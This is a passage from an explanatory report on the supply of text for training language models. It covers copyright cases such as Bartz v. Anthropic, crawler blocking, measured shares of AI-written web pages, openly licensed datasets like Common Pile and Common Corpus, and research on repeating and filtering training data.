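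Books are a denser source of good prose. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million from pirate libraries, and later spent many millions of dollars on printed copies, often second-hand, which contractors cut out of their bindings, scanned and threw away. Writers sued, and in June 2025 the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* found that fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent, covered the books Anthropic had bought but not the pirated ones (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, *Market Design for AI*, 2026).

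Anthropic then settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026). It covers roughly 500,000 books, at about $3,000 each.

A book of 100,000 words has about 125,000 tokens, so a data set of 15 trillion tokens, like Llama 3's, would need 120 million books. At $3,000 each, they would cost $360 billion. Buying and scanning books is much cheaper. If it cost $10 a book, which is only a guess, a well-funded start-up could afford a million books for $10 million, but they would provide 125 billion tokens, less than 1% of such a data set. A university could also scan books, but the ruling does not permit publishing the scans, so this route cannot produce an open data set.

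Other judges have disagreed about the law. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same month on very similar facts, another California judge found Meta's training on pirated books was fair use, but stressed that the authors had presented a weak case and could have won with better evidence. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries, but The Rio Times notes that the court distinguished the tool from generative AI. For now, the safest reading is that developers should buy their copies and avoid building a direct substitute for the source.

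Dai and colleagues doubt that either free use of text or required payment would keep people writing. Free use reduces what authors earn. If AI companies have to pay, a few powerful buyers can push the price down, and in the paper's mathematical model the most original writers lose most, because an AI company prefers typical text. Dai and colleagues propose a body that bargains for all creators together and pays each according to their contribution. The proposal assumes that this body knows what each contribution is worth, which nobody can yet measure well.

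### Who should be able to read the web?

Site owners have good reasons to block crawlers. A chatbot that answers from their work competes with them. Conroy cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which people who saw an AI summary on Google clicked an ordinary result 8% of the time, about half as often as people who saw no summary. Crawling also costs owners money, and Cloudflare estimates that more than half of the traffic from well-behaved crawlers goes to pages that have not changed.

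Longpre and colleagues accept that creators should have a say, but worry that the refusals most affect people the site owners had no objection to. Researchers, archives and non-profits mostly rely on Common Crawl, which more than 10,000 research articles have cited. Yet of the sites in the 2024 audit that barred any of the crawlers studied, 83% barred Common Crawl's and 32% barred the Internet Archive's. Thunderbit found that Common Crawl's bot had become the most blocked, at 16.3% of top sites, ahead of GPTBot at 15.8%. A blocked company can buy a licence, but a university group usually cannot.

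The owners can fairly reply that Common Crawl gives its archive to everyone, so admitting it for scholars also admits the AI companies. Ordinary robots.txt rules cannot prevent this because they cover who visits, not what they do with the text. Longpre and colleagues proposed a signal that would let owners permit, for example, only non-commercial AI. Cloudflare's newer Content Signals come closer to this. They are lines in robots.txt that state whether a page may be used for search or training, and 4.6% of the start-up sites carried one. But they do not distinguish a student's model from a large company's.

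### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

The supply of new text also depends on people continuing to publish. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, has long been a rich source of text about code. Dai and colleagues cite several studies of its decline after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

In one of these, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tried to separate ChatGPT's effect from a decline that had already begun. They compared activity on Stack Overflow with activity on four forums that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and two were about mathematics, which early ChatGPT did badly. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to the others.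 This is probably an underestimate, because some users of the comparison forums must have switched to ChatGPT too.

Experienced and inexperienced users cut back their posting by similar amounts, and votes on the remaining posts hardly changed, so the site lost more than trivial questions. However, Gordon Burtch and colleagues (2024) found no such fall in Reddit's programming communities, perhaps because people also go there to socialise.

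People still ask these questions, but they now ask chatbots many of them. Those conversations are not published, so only the company running the chatbot can learn from them.

### How much of the web do machines write?

In 2022 a Europol report estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. Measured shares are far lower, though they depend heavily on which pages researchers count.

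| | Graphite (2025) | Pew Research Center (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 65,000 articles and listicles | 490,000 English pages of all kinds |
| Published or crawled | January 2020 to May 2025 | January 2021 to July 2026 |
| Counts as AI | over half of the text flagged | score of at least 0.2 out of 1 |
| Result | about half of new articles | 10% of all pages, 35% of dated new ones |

Graphite, a search-marketing firm, took its articles from Common Crawl. It split each article into 500-word pieces and ran an AI detector on every piece, according to the method reprinted in KTVZ's *More articles are now created by AI than humans*. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that AI articles briefly outnumbered human ones before the two evened out. Graphite repeated the analysis with three other detectors, and Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports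 that the numbers were still about equal.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, drew 10,000 pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots for Pew. In July 2026, 10% of the pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Many pages are older than ChatGPT, and among pages dated after its release, the share was 35%. In samples from 2026, about 9% of .com pages showed signs of AI, as did about 5% of .org pages and 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

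Graphite's figure is higher mainly because Graphite counted only articles and lists, which marketers can produce cheaply in bulk. Pew's 35% is also uncertain, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date that software can read, and those pages may not be typical.

Both results rest on detectors, which are models trained to tell human and machine writing apart. They learn statistical patterns of word choice and sentence structure, such as frequent use of "delve", and return a score. According to Briefly's *The web is still mostly written by humans, study finds*, Graphite's 2025 detector flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT, which people had almost certainly written, and missed 0.6% of articles that Graphite had generated with GPT-4o. If those rates held everywhere, a measured machine-written share of 50% would mean a true share of 48%. But the GPT-4o test was easy, because it used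 a single model and unedited text.

Pew Research Center checked its detector, a free model from the company Pangram, against Pangram's commercial one on 62,370 pages. The two agreed on 96% of pages, but most pages are written by people, so two detectors that each flagged about 5% of pages as machine-written at random would agree on 90%. Pew's measure of agreement beyond chance was 0.61 out of 1, which implies that both detectors flagged fewer than half of the pages that at least one of them flagged.

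The estimated share of AI-written pages is more reliable than the label on any one page, because wrongly flagged pages partly cancel out missed ones. Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so if it missed few AI-written pages, the true share in July 2026 was perhaps 9%.

Developers who want human text therefore face this problem mainly in new pages. Older crawls contain hardly any machine writing, but every new crawl needs a filter. A detector that disagrees with its maker's better model on so many flagged pages will let some AI text through and discard some human writing. How much that matters depends on how machine-written text affects the models trained on it, which researchers have tested directly.

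## Openly shared data sets: how much there is and who can use it

A developer who cannot crawl the web or buy licences can still download data that other people have collected. Much of it is on the Hugging Face Hub, a website where anyone can publish data sets and models. In *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) tried to collect the creation date, size, download count and descriptive tags of all 570,802 data sets on the site as of December 1, 2025, and got usable results for 554,300.

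Since March 2022, the number of data sets people upload each month has risen more than tenfold. The volume of new data has risen nearly a thousandfold, from tens of terabytes a month to peaks above a petabyte (a million gigabytes). The average new data set must therefore have become much larger.

Most of these data sets get little use. The most popular 1%, or 5,543 data sets, account for 87.3% of all downloads, so on average each has been downloaded almost 700 times as often as a data set outside that group. In November 2025 the top 1%'s share was slightly lower, at 81.7%. The 2021 survey of papers found that most published industrial research used open data, and the census suggests that a few thousand data sets meet most of that demand. Download counts are a rough guide to use, because one program that fetches the same file a thousand times counts as much as a thousand people who each download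 it once.

### What the census leaves out

The tenfold rise in uploads is good evidence that people are sharing more data, but weaker evidence that the supply of useful data has grown as fast. Wilson and colleagues do not describe removing duplicates, so they may have counted a data set ten times if ten people uploaded it. They also included data sets generated by models or simulators.

Uploaders choose the tags for their data sets and often leave them blank. Only 78% of data sets have a tag for the type of data (text, images, video and so on), and the untagged ones take up 51% of the storage. As a result, nobody can tell from the census how much of the petabyte-a-month growth is text.

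It also covers a single website. Zenodo, a repository used mostly by scientists, is another large one. Strandberg, Peterseil and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from Publishing Open Data in Industry-Academia Collaboration*, collected records of 280,732 data sets published there by the end of 2023, and the number grew over time.

Strandberg and colleagues also recorded the licences, which the Hugging Face census did not. They found that 67.9% of the Zenodo data sets had a Creative Commons licence that requires users to credit the author, sometimes with further conditions such as a ban on commercial use. Another 26.6% were released with all rights waived, and 4.9% had no clear licence. These figures may be a poor guide to what uploaders wanted, since Zenodo selects the credit-only licence by default. Without a default licence, people often forget to choose one. In a European research project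 that the same group surveyed, four of the 13 published data sets had no licence, so people could download them but had no clear permission to use them.

### Web text that anyone can download

The largest open text collection, DCLM-Pool, contains more than 240 trillion tokens. According to *DataComp-LM* (2024), it consists of unfiltered text extracted from every Common Crawl archive from 2013 to 2022. The compressed data set is 340 terabytes and would take about a month to download at one gigabit per second. The Hugging Face census missed it because Common Crawl hosts the full pool itself.

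Epoch AI's estimate for the text in Common Crawl was lower, at 130 trillion tokens. Part of the difference is probably repetition, because Common Crawl saves many pages more than once. Under Epoch AI's assumption about quality, the pool contains 24 to 96 trillion usable tokens, including repeated text. Anyone with enough computers could therefore probably assemble a data set about as large as the largest that developers have disclosed, without crawling the web themselves.

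Most people start from a smaller, cleaner set. *Dolma* (2024) describes a set of three trillion tokens. Its web portion comes from 24 Common Crawl archives and older collections. Hugging Face's FineWeb, a more heavily filtered version of Common Crawl, has become a standard point of comparison for other data sets. Its successors include FineWeb-Edu, which keeps pages with educational value, and FineWeb 2, which covers many languages.

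These collections come with open licences, but Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, point out that the licence on Dolma and FineWeb applies to the collection as a whole and not to the documents in it. The people who wrote the web pages still hold their copyrights. A start-up that trains on FineWeb therefore depends on fair use or a similar exception, as OpenAI does, but has less money for legal costs.

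Open data sets can also disappear. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) lists several that disappeared after complaints, including Books3, a collection of books that many developers had used, and the popular MATH benchmark. Researchers then cannot repeat the earlier work. DCLM-Pool has some protection against disappearing because its files match Common Crawl's one to one. When Common Crawl deletes a page at its owner's request, the pool's maintainers can delete the same page.

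### Text that its owners allow anyone to reuse

A much smaller body of text is safe to copy, change and sell. Kandpal and colleagues call text "openly licensed" if the copyright holder has explicitly allowed anyone to use, change and share it for any purpose. This definition includes Creative Commons licences that require only credit, or credit and the same licence on adapted versions (share-alike), and common software licences such as the MIT licence. It excludes licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation. Text in the public domain, such as very old books and the writings of US federal employees, is also safe.

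Licence labels are often wrong. People repost other people's work under open licences they have no right to grant, which Kandpal and colleagues call licence laundering. On a web page, a Creative Commons badge may apply only to a photograph. To find reliable web text, Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 Common Crawl archives for pages with open licences, then checked by hand the thousand sites that supplied the most text and kept 537. Further filtering left 58 gigabytes, or about 15 billion tokens, from an archive that holds on the order of a hundred trillion tokens.

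Builders of licensed data sets get their text mainly from governments, libraries, scientific journals and programmers. The Common Pile, which Kandpal and colleagues published in June 2025, drew 7,558 gigabytes of text from 30 sources. Filtering and removing duplicates cut it to 1,838 gigabytes, or about 460 billion tokens at the four bytes per token they used. Most of the loss was computer code, which shrank from 4,775 gigabytes to 260. Patents made up 36% of the filtered text.

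Common Corpus, which the French company PleIAs published the same month, is larger, with two trillion tokens. It has 886 billion tokens of old books and newspapers, 407 billion of government and legal documents, and smaller amounts of science, code and web text. Langlais and colleagues found that less than 1% of its web domains were among the thousand largest in FineWeb, so it gives developers text that the usual crawls miss. Much of this text comes from PDF files and library scans. They used a model to correct the scanned text, and trained their own smaller model on a filtered version of about one trillion tokens.

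| Data set | Tokens | Main languages | Notable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile (2025) | 0.46 trillion after filtering | English | no text written by language models |
| Common Corpus (2025) | 2.0 trillion, about 1 trillion after filtering | 48% English, 14% French | allows share-alike |
| KL3M (2025) | 1.2 trillion | English | no share-alike text |
| MixtureVitae (2025) | 0.21 trillion | mostly English | includes model-written text |
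| German Commons (2025) | 0.15 trillion | German | allows share-alike |

These sizes cannot be added together because several sets include the same patents, court rulings and code. Their makers also disagree about what belongs in them. Kandpal and colleagues did not use OpenAlex, a catalogue of scientific papers, because its licence records are unreliable, while Langlais and colleagues built most of their science collection on it. Kandpal and colleagues' standard would exclude some of Common Corpus's two trillion tokens.

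### Models trained only on licensed text

Kandpal and colleagues trained two seven-billion-parameter models, called Comma, on the filtered Common Pile, one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The data set had less than half a trillion tokens, so they repeated the better sources. In the shorter run, for example, scientific papers appeared six times, but only a quarter of the patents were included.

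They compared the models with others of the same size trained on the same number of tokens of unlicensed text. They also included Qwen3 8B to show what a recent model trained on far more text could do. The table gives percentage scores on MMLU (exam questions), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending for an everyday scene) and HumanEval (writing short programs, with ten attempts at each), and the average for all 11 tests.

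| Model | Training text | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, 1 trillion | licensed | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 | 54.7 |
| Llama 1 7B, 1 trillion | unlicensed | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B, 1 trillion | unlicensed | 40.3 | 72.6 | 27.6 | 54.5 |
| Comma, 2 trillion | licensed | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, 2 trillion | unlicensed | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 | 55.8 |
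| DeepSeek LLM 7B, 2 trillion | unlicensed | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, 36 trillion | unlicensed | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 71.3 |

Comma matches its rivals on average, partly because two of the 11 tests measure programming, where it is strong because its data includes plenty of well-documented code. Without those two, the shorter run averages 58.9, about a point behind four of its five rivals. Comma does well on exam questions but badly on everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that licensed collections have too few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sports. People seldom put an open licence on such writing.

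They also ran a more controlled comparison, training otherwise identical models of 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several data sets. The model trained on FineWeb averaged 43.7% on seven tests, compared with 40.8% for the Common Pile and 37.6% for Common Corpus. The tests were in English, which put Common Corpus at a disadvantage because half of it is in other languages.

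Langlais and colleagues tested their own models in many languages. Their model with 1.2 billion parameters scored 79.7% on a grammar test, almost level with the 79.9% of Google's similar-sized Gemma 3. On two tests of everyday reasoning, it scored 52.6% and 54.1%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two possible answers. Gemma scored about 59% on both.

Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) reported the best results for a set of this kind with *MixtureVitae*. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on 300 billion tokens, did better than one trained on FineWeb-Edu and came close to one trained on a filtered subset of DCLM-Pool. However, MixtureVitae has a looser standard. It includes government websites without explicit licences and a large amount of text written by openly licensed models. Those models had usually been trained on unlicensed web pages, and Kandpal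 and colleagues excluded text from such models because nobody has established whether it can carry an open licence. MixtureVitae also includes the training questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which Nguyen and colleagues then tested the model. Their strong maths results are therefore weak evidence of how well a model can do when trained only on licensed human writing. On HellaSwag, their model was level with Comma and behind the models trained on unlicensed text, the same weakness that Kandpal and colleagues found.

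### How far short the licensed text falls

DeepSeek trained its largest V4 model on 33 trillion tokens in 2026. Dividing Common Corpus by that figure gives

2.0 trillion ÷ 33 trillion ≈ 6%

The filtered version would supply about 3%, and the filtered Common Pile 1.4%. Even if the five data sets in the table above did not overlap, they would total about 4 trillion tokens, an eighth of the amount. Training on all of Common Corpus four times, the middle value that Epoch AI used for repetition, would be equivalent to about 8 trillion tokens.

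Langlais and colleagues conclude that their data set is only large enough for small models. That depends on how much text a developer thinks a model of a given size needs. At 20 tokens per parameter, two trillion tokens are enough for a model of 100 billion parameters, which is larger than Chinchilla. Training it would take about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of what DeepSeek-V3 used. A licensed-only model on the scale of the best ones of 2022 is therefore possible. If developers followed today's practice of overtraining, the model would have to be small, since even the smallest version of Qwen3, with 0.6 billion parameters, was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

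The supply of licensed text is growing, but much more slowly than the largest training sets have grown. Kandpal and colleagues found that about half of the text in the Common Pile was created since 2020. That suggests the supply doubles in about five years, growing 15% a year, whereas the largest training sets grow 2.4-fold a year in Epoch AI's trend. If training runs stayed at 33 trillion tokens and licensed text grew 15% a year from Common Corpus's size, it would reach 33 trillion tokens in about 20 years. Collecting more existing text could shorten that time. Langlais and colleagues describe an "open data paradox", in which major sources of open content are barely visible online, and believe that their collection, Common Corpus, is far from complete.

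### Languages other than English

Open data is spread even more unevenly across languages than across sources. Only about a tenth of the data sets in the Hugging Face census have a language tag. Wilson and colleagues found 7,934 languages in those tags, which is more than people speak today, so the tags must include some dead languages or dialects. Of these languages, 96% appear only in data sets that mix several languages. The other 306 have at least one single-language data set, and 97 of those have exactly one.

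| | Share of tagged data volume | Share of Common Crawl pages | Share of the world's speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57.4% | 42.1% | 18.5% |
| Chinese | 1.0% | 5.6% | 14.3% |
| Spanish | 0.2% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Arabic | 0.2% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| German | 0.3% | 5.7% | 1.6% |
| Japanese | 3.1% | 5.6% | 1.5% |

The first column counts only data sets in a single language. Multilingual sets make up another 35% of the volume. Most of them include some English, and no one has broken that share down by language. The shortage of Spanish or German text is therefore less extreme than it appears in the table. There are also signs of a shift away from English-only data sets, which account for 79% of all downloads to date but 68% of those in November 2025. The corresponding shares for multilingual sets that include English are 12% and 20%.

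The amount of licensed text in a language depends more on the history of libraries and governments than on the number of speakers. Common Corpus has 969 billion tokens of English, 275 billion of French and 112 billion of German. It also has 36 billion tokens of Latin, 16 times as much as Chinese and 78 times as much as Hindi. This is because Europe's digitised libraries hold many Latin books. Tamil is not among the corpus's 50 largest languages, so the corpus has less than 0.35 billion tokens of it.

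These amounts limit what a developer can build with licensed text in one language. *The German Commons* (Gienapp and Schlatt, 2025) gathers 154.56 billion tokens of German from 41 sources, enough for a model of almost eight billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Common Corpus's 0.46 billion tokens of Hindi would be enough for only 23 million parameters. Developers can train one model on many languages so that it applies what it learned from English to the others, but its training data then includes little writing by people who use those languages every day.

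People building data sets for smaller languages also face the unsettled legal question of whether a trained model is an adaptation of its training text. If it is, a share-alike licence on the text might oblige the developer to release the model on the same terms. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a Dutch-first data set whose makers assume that models are adaptations. They left out all Creative Commons text with share-alike, non-commercial or no-adaptation terms, because they want companies to be able to use the resulting models. This excludes share-alike sources such as Wikipedia and the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange, which made up 22% of the training text in the shorter Comma run. Losing a similar share would do more harm in Dutch, which has far less text.

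*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil model, takes the opposite view, that a model is neither a copy nor an adaptation of its data, but admits that the law has not settled the point. The developers released their model under a licence that allows commercial use. They also needed software to turn scanned pages into text. One supplier's licence treats any model trained substantially on the software's output as a derivative, and another forbids training on the output without written permission. One of the developers' Tamil data sets was labelled with an open software licence, although the English original allows only non-commercial use.

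## Getting more from the same text: repetition and filtering

Developers who cannot find more text can train on what they have several times, or keep only the best parts. The compute-optimal rule counts all tokens alike, so it doesn't account for repetition or filtering.

### What a repeated token is worth

Until 2023, most developers trained a large language model on each text only once. One exception was Galactica, a science model trained with 4.25 passes through 106 billion tokens. Its developers did not train a comparison model on new text, so nobody could tell how much worse repeated text was.

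In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) compared training on repeated text with training on new text. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on parts of the C4 web collection. In some runs they fixed the model's size and compute and varied how much of the text was new. In others they fixed the amount of distinct text, at 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion tokens, and added passes or parameters.

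Up to four passes made little difference. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion tokens once. Later passes added less, and after about 16 they added almost nothing. To describe this, Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula for effective data, the amount of new text that would have been worth as much as the repeated text:

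effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of passes. R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose value. Its best fit was about 15.4, so each repeat is worth about 6% less than the one before.

Training for four passes over a set of 10 trillion tokens repeats the text three times. The repeats are worth 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4)), or about 2.7, times the original set, which adds the equivalent of about 27 trillion tokens.

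| Passes | Tokens read | Equivalent new text | Value of the last pass, compared with new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 100% |
| 2 | 20 trillion | 20 trillion | 97% |
| 4 | 40 trillion | 37 trillion | 85% |
| 10 | 100 trillion | 78 trillion | 58% |
| 20 | 200 trillion | 119 trillion | 30% |
| No limit | – | 164 trillion | 0% |

Twenty passes over the same text take five times as much compute as four passes and are equivalent to 3.2 times as much new text. Epoch AI's middle assumption, that repetition multiplies the stock of text by four, corresponds to a little over four passes.

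Too many passes over the same text can cause overfitting, in which a model starts to memorise the text and gets worse at predicting anything else. The formula doesn't account for this, so it allows extra passes to become useless but never harmful. Muennighoff and colleagues saw overfitting but left most of those runs out when fitting the formula, arguing that a developer can stop training earlier.

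### Larger models on the same text

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared each run that repeated its text with two others, one trained on the same text once and one trained on the same total number of tokens, all new. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. Later passes lost value fastest in models with few tokens per parameter. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones after four or five passes at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300.

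They also trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens. The best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with 2 billion. When they gave larger models proportionally more web text, the best number stayed near four at every size. Both results follow from one quantity, which *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) had also used:

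z = repeats × parameters ÷ distinct tokens

The extra loss from repetition grew almost in proportion to z. A larger model trained on the same text has a higher z, so it overfits sooner. This explains why earlier studies seemed to disagree. In 2022 Danny Hernandez and colleagues found that repeating just 0.1% of the data 100 times seriously harmed the model, because z is very high for so little text. Four passes at 20 tokens per parameter give a z of only about 0.6, which is consistent with the small losses Muennighoff and colleagues measured.

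The new measurements are evidence against the 2023 formula at high numbers of passes, though the two studies agree when there are only a few. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text, which is impossible under the formula.

Today's large developers would probably lose little by repeating their text a few times. Many of their models are trained on hundreds of tokens per parameter, which makes z small. But the largest model in these experiments had 2 billion parameters, and Chai and Xiong measured only how well models predicted new text, not how well they performed other tasks.

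The order of the repeats also matters. Repeating each portion of text many times in a row, instead of once per pass through the data, raised the loss (average prediction error) by up to 0.46 bits per byte of text, more than 20 times the increase from four well-spaced passes. Repetition was also more harmful for computer code than for books, probably because code is more predictable.

### Little text and a lot of compute

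Overfitting depends partly on the training method. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. With ordinary settings, extra passes over the text and extra parameters both eventually made the models worse.

They then increased weight decay, which discourages memorising by pulling every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. The best setting for the largest models was more than 30 times the usual one. With it, the loss kept falling as models grew, up to the largest they tried, which had 1.4 billion parameters. That is seven parameters per token, 140 times Chinchilla's ratio.

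They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than a single model of any size would, according to the fitted curve. Kim and colleagues estimated that the ordinary method would need about five times as much text to match the best combination of the two techniques.

The factor of five is the limit for infinitely many models of infinite size, so no real run would achieve all of it. Kim and colleagues also tested a version that needs less compute. They trained one small model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. In a separate test on mathematical web text, an ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens beat a model trained once on 73 billion.

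These methods are hard to use at the scale of the largest data sets. At seven parameters per token, a model trained on the 100 trillion distinct tokens in Epoch AI's estimate would need 700 trillion parameters, hundreds of times more than any model known today. The methods look much more useful for languages with little training text. Common Corpus has 0.46 billion tokens of Hindi, only about twice as much text as Kim and colleagues used.

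### Varying the text between passes

Another way to prevent memorising is to change what the model sees on each pass. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) recommends joining documents into new sequences each time and updating the model after smaller batches of text. Chai and Xiong tried splitting the same words into different tokens on each pass. This made results worse with up to four passes and better with eight or more, so it helps only developers who are very short of text.

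Diffusion language models get a different exercise each time they reread a text, because they learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a passage, while a standard model predicts only the next one. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds on the same 10 billion tokens of Python code. The diffusion model overtook the standard one after about 150 passes, or 1.5 trillion tokens. In another test, a diffusion model with a billion parameters learned from just a billion tokens of text and scored over 56% on HellaSwag and 33% on MMLU. Random guessing gets 25% on both, so its knowledge was still very limited.

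Researchers disagree about whether the benefit comes from the diffusion design itself. Ni and colleagues found that adding noise to standard models helped but did not close the gap with diffusion models. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) traces most of the benefit to hiding random tokens, and reports that standard models do as well or better when trained with token hiding and weight decay. Diffusion can also take more compute than standard training when new text is available. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) cites an estimate that it may need up to 16 times as much for a single pass.

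Repetition can help in post-training too. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares many passes over 200 worked examples of long reasoning with one pass over much larger sets, using the same number of training steps. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored higher on maths and science tests after repeated training on the 200 examples, and it lost less of its general knowledge.

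### How Olmo 3's developers chose their text

Filtering removes text that is hardly worth training on even once. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI filtered its data, starting with 104 Common Crawl archives.

| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Original archives | 252.6 billion |
| Remove spam, adult sites, very short or long pages and anything not in English | 38.8 billion |
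| Remove exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Remove near-copies, such as one article on several sites | 9.8 billion |
| Remove long passages that appear in many documents | 9.7 billion |

Less than 4% of the documents remained, containing about 8 trillion tokens. Two small classifiers then sorted them into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. The quality classifier learned from examples of good text, mostly chatbot conversations and simple explanations from a Reddit forum, and ordinary text from the general web. A high score therefore means that a page resembles a helpful answer, which is narrower than the usual meaning of quality.

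To choose the mix of topics, Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models, each on a different mixture, and tested them. They fitted a formula that predicted the test results from the mixture, then used it to find the mixture with the best predicted result. That mixture contained much more science, mathematics and software than the web does.

They checked this by training billion-parameter models on the chosen mixture and on the natural one, with the same number of tokens. The chosen mixture reduced the error on the correct test answers by an average of 0.056 bits per byte across 54 tests, and by 0.209 on the test that gained most. Results got worse on 13 tests, but never by more than 0.035. This is good evidence that selection matters, because only the mixture differed. The gain might be smaller on other kinds of task, since they had optimised the mixture for tests like these.

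Ettinger and colleagues drew a final training set of 5.9 trillion tokens, including repeats, from a pool of 9.3 trillion. They used their 137 billion tokens of code about three times and 34 billion tokens of mathematical web pages about four and a half times. They repeated the best web pages up to seven times and left out the worst. In a smaller experiment, repeating the top 5% of pages and filling the rest of the training set with single copies of other pages worked better than using the top quarter once.

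### Does quality now matter more than quantity?

Stanford HAI argues that performance gains increasingly come from improving existing data sets rather than acquiring more data, and uses Olmo 3 as its main example. It reports that Olmo 3.1 Think, a later version with 32 billion parameters, performed comparably to xAI's Grok 4, which has about 3 trillion, "through pruning, deduplication, and curation alone". It shows results for one test, AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems for American high-school students.

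Olmo scored 78.1% on that test and Grok 4 scored 92.7%, so Olmo made three times as many mistakes. The comparison also uses parameter counts and doesn't give how much text Grok 4 was trained on, so it cannot show whether better text made up for having less of it.

Three models of the same size make a better test.

| Model, 32 billion parameters | Pre-training tokens | AIME 2025 | GPQA (hard science questions) | MMLU | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
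|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 Instruct | up to 6 trillion | 0.9% | 36.4% | 77.1% | 10.6% |
| Olmo 3.1 Think | about 6 trillion | 78.1% | 57.5% | 86.4% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3 | about 36 trillion | 70.9% | 67.3% | 88.8% | 90.2% |

By the token count on Ai2's *OLMo 2* page, the older model had as much text as its successor, Olmo 3, but it still failed almost every competition problem. Better selection of text explains some of the difference, but probably not much. Before post-training, Olmo 3 led OLMo 2 by 8 points on a group of maths tests and 19 on programming, and was about level on general knowledge. Even those gains include the effect of a late stage of training on 100 billion tokens, more than half of them written by other models.

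Most of the jump on AIME must therefore come from teaching the model to reason step by step, so curation alone does not explain it. Ettinger and colleagues trained the model on worked solutions and then used reinforcement learning, which they continued for another 21 days after the first release. OLMo 2 had no comparable reasoning training. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post by one of the developers, describes 2025 as the year in which the whole industry rebuilt its training around reasoning.

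The comparison with Qwen3 supports a weaker version of the claim. With a sixth of the text, Olmo 3.1 did better on AIME and came within 3 points on MMLU, but it was 10 points behind on hard science questions and 7 behind on programming. Post-training affects these scores too, so the gaps don't measure the value of the extra 30 trillion tokens. Still, the results show that a developer can build a strong model of this size from about 6 trillion well-chosen tokens. Nobody has shown that a much larger model would do as well on so little text.

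### A smaller demand and a smaller stock

Filtering lets a model reach a given quality with fewer tokens, but it also shrinks the supply of text. If a developer discards half of the text and then needs half as many tokens, the text runs short just as soon as it would have without filtering.

Muennighoff and colleagues tested filtering and repetition together. They started with 178 billion tokens, kept the quarter that was most predictable to a model trained on Wikipedia, and trained a new model on it for almost two passes, or 84 billion tokens in total. This model did better on language tasks than one trained on a single pass through 84 billion unfiltered tokens. It needed only 44 billion distinct tokens, about half as many, but selecting them took twice as much raw text. Removing duplicates did not improve scores in the same experiment. The team advised developers who are short of text to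 filter only noisy data sets.

The 8 trillion tokens of web text kept for Olmo 3 are about 6% of Epoch AI's estimate for Common Crawl. This is below the 10% to 40% of web text that Epoch AI assumes is usable, but the Olmo team kept only English. If English makes up 42% of the archive's text, as it does of its pages, the team kept about 15% of the English text, which is within that range.

A sixfold saving in text, like the one between Qwen3 and Olmo 3, would offset about two years of growth in demand at 2.4-fold a year. Filtering alone would probably save less, because Qwen3's developers also filtered their text and the two models differ in many other ways.

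Removing a duplicate loses almost no information, since another copy remains. But a page with a low quality score may contain facts that appear nowhere else, like the pages that Z.ai's classifier was trained to recover.

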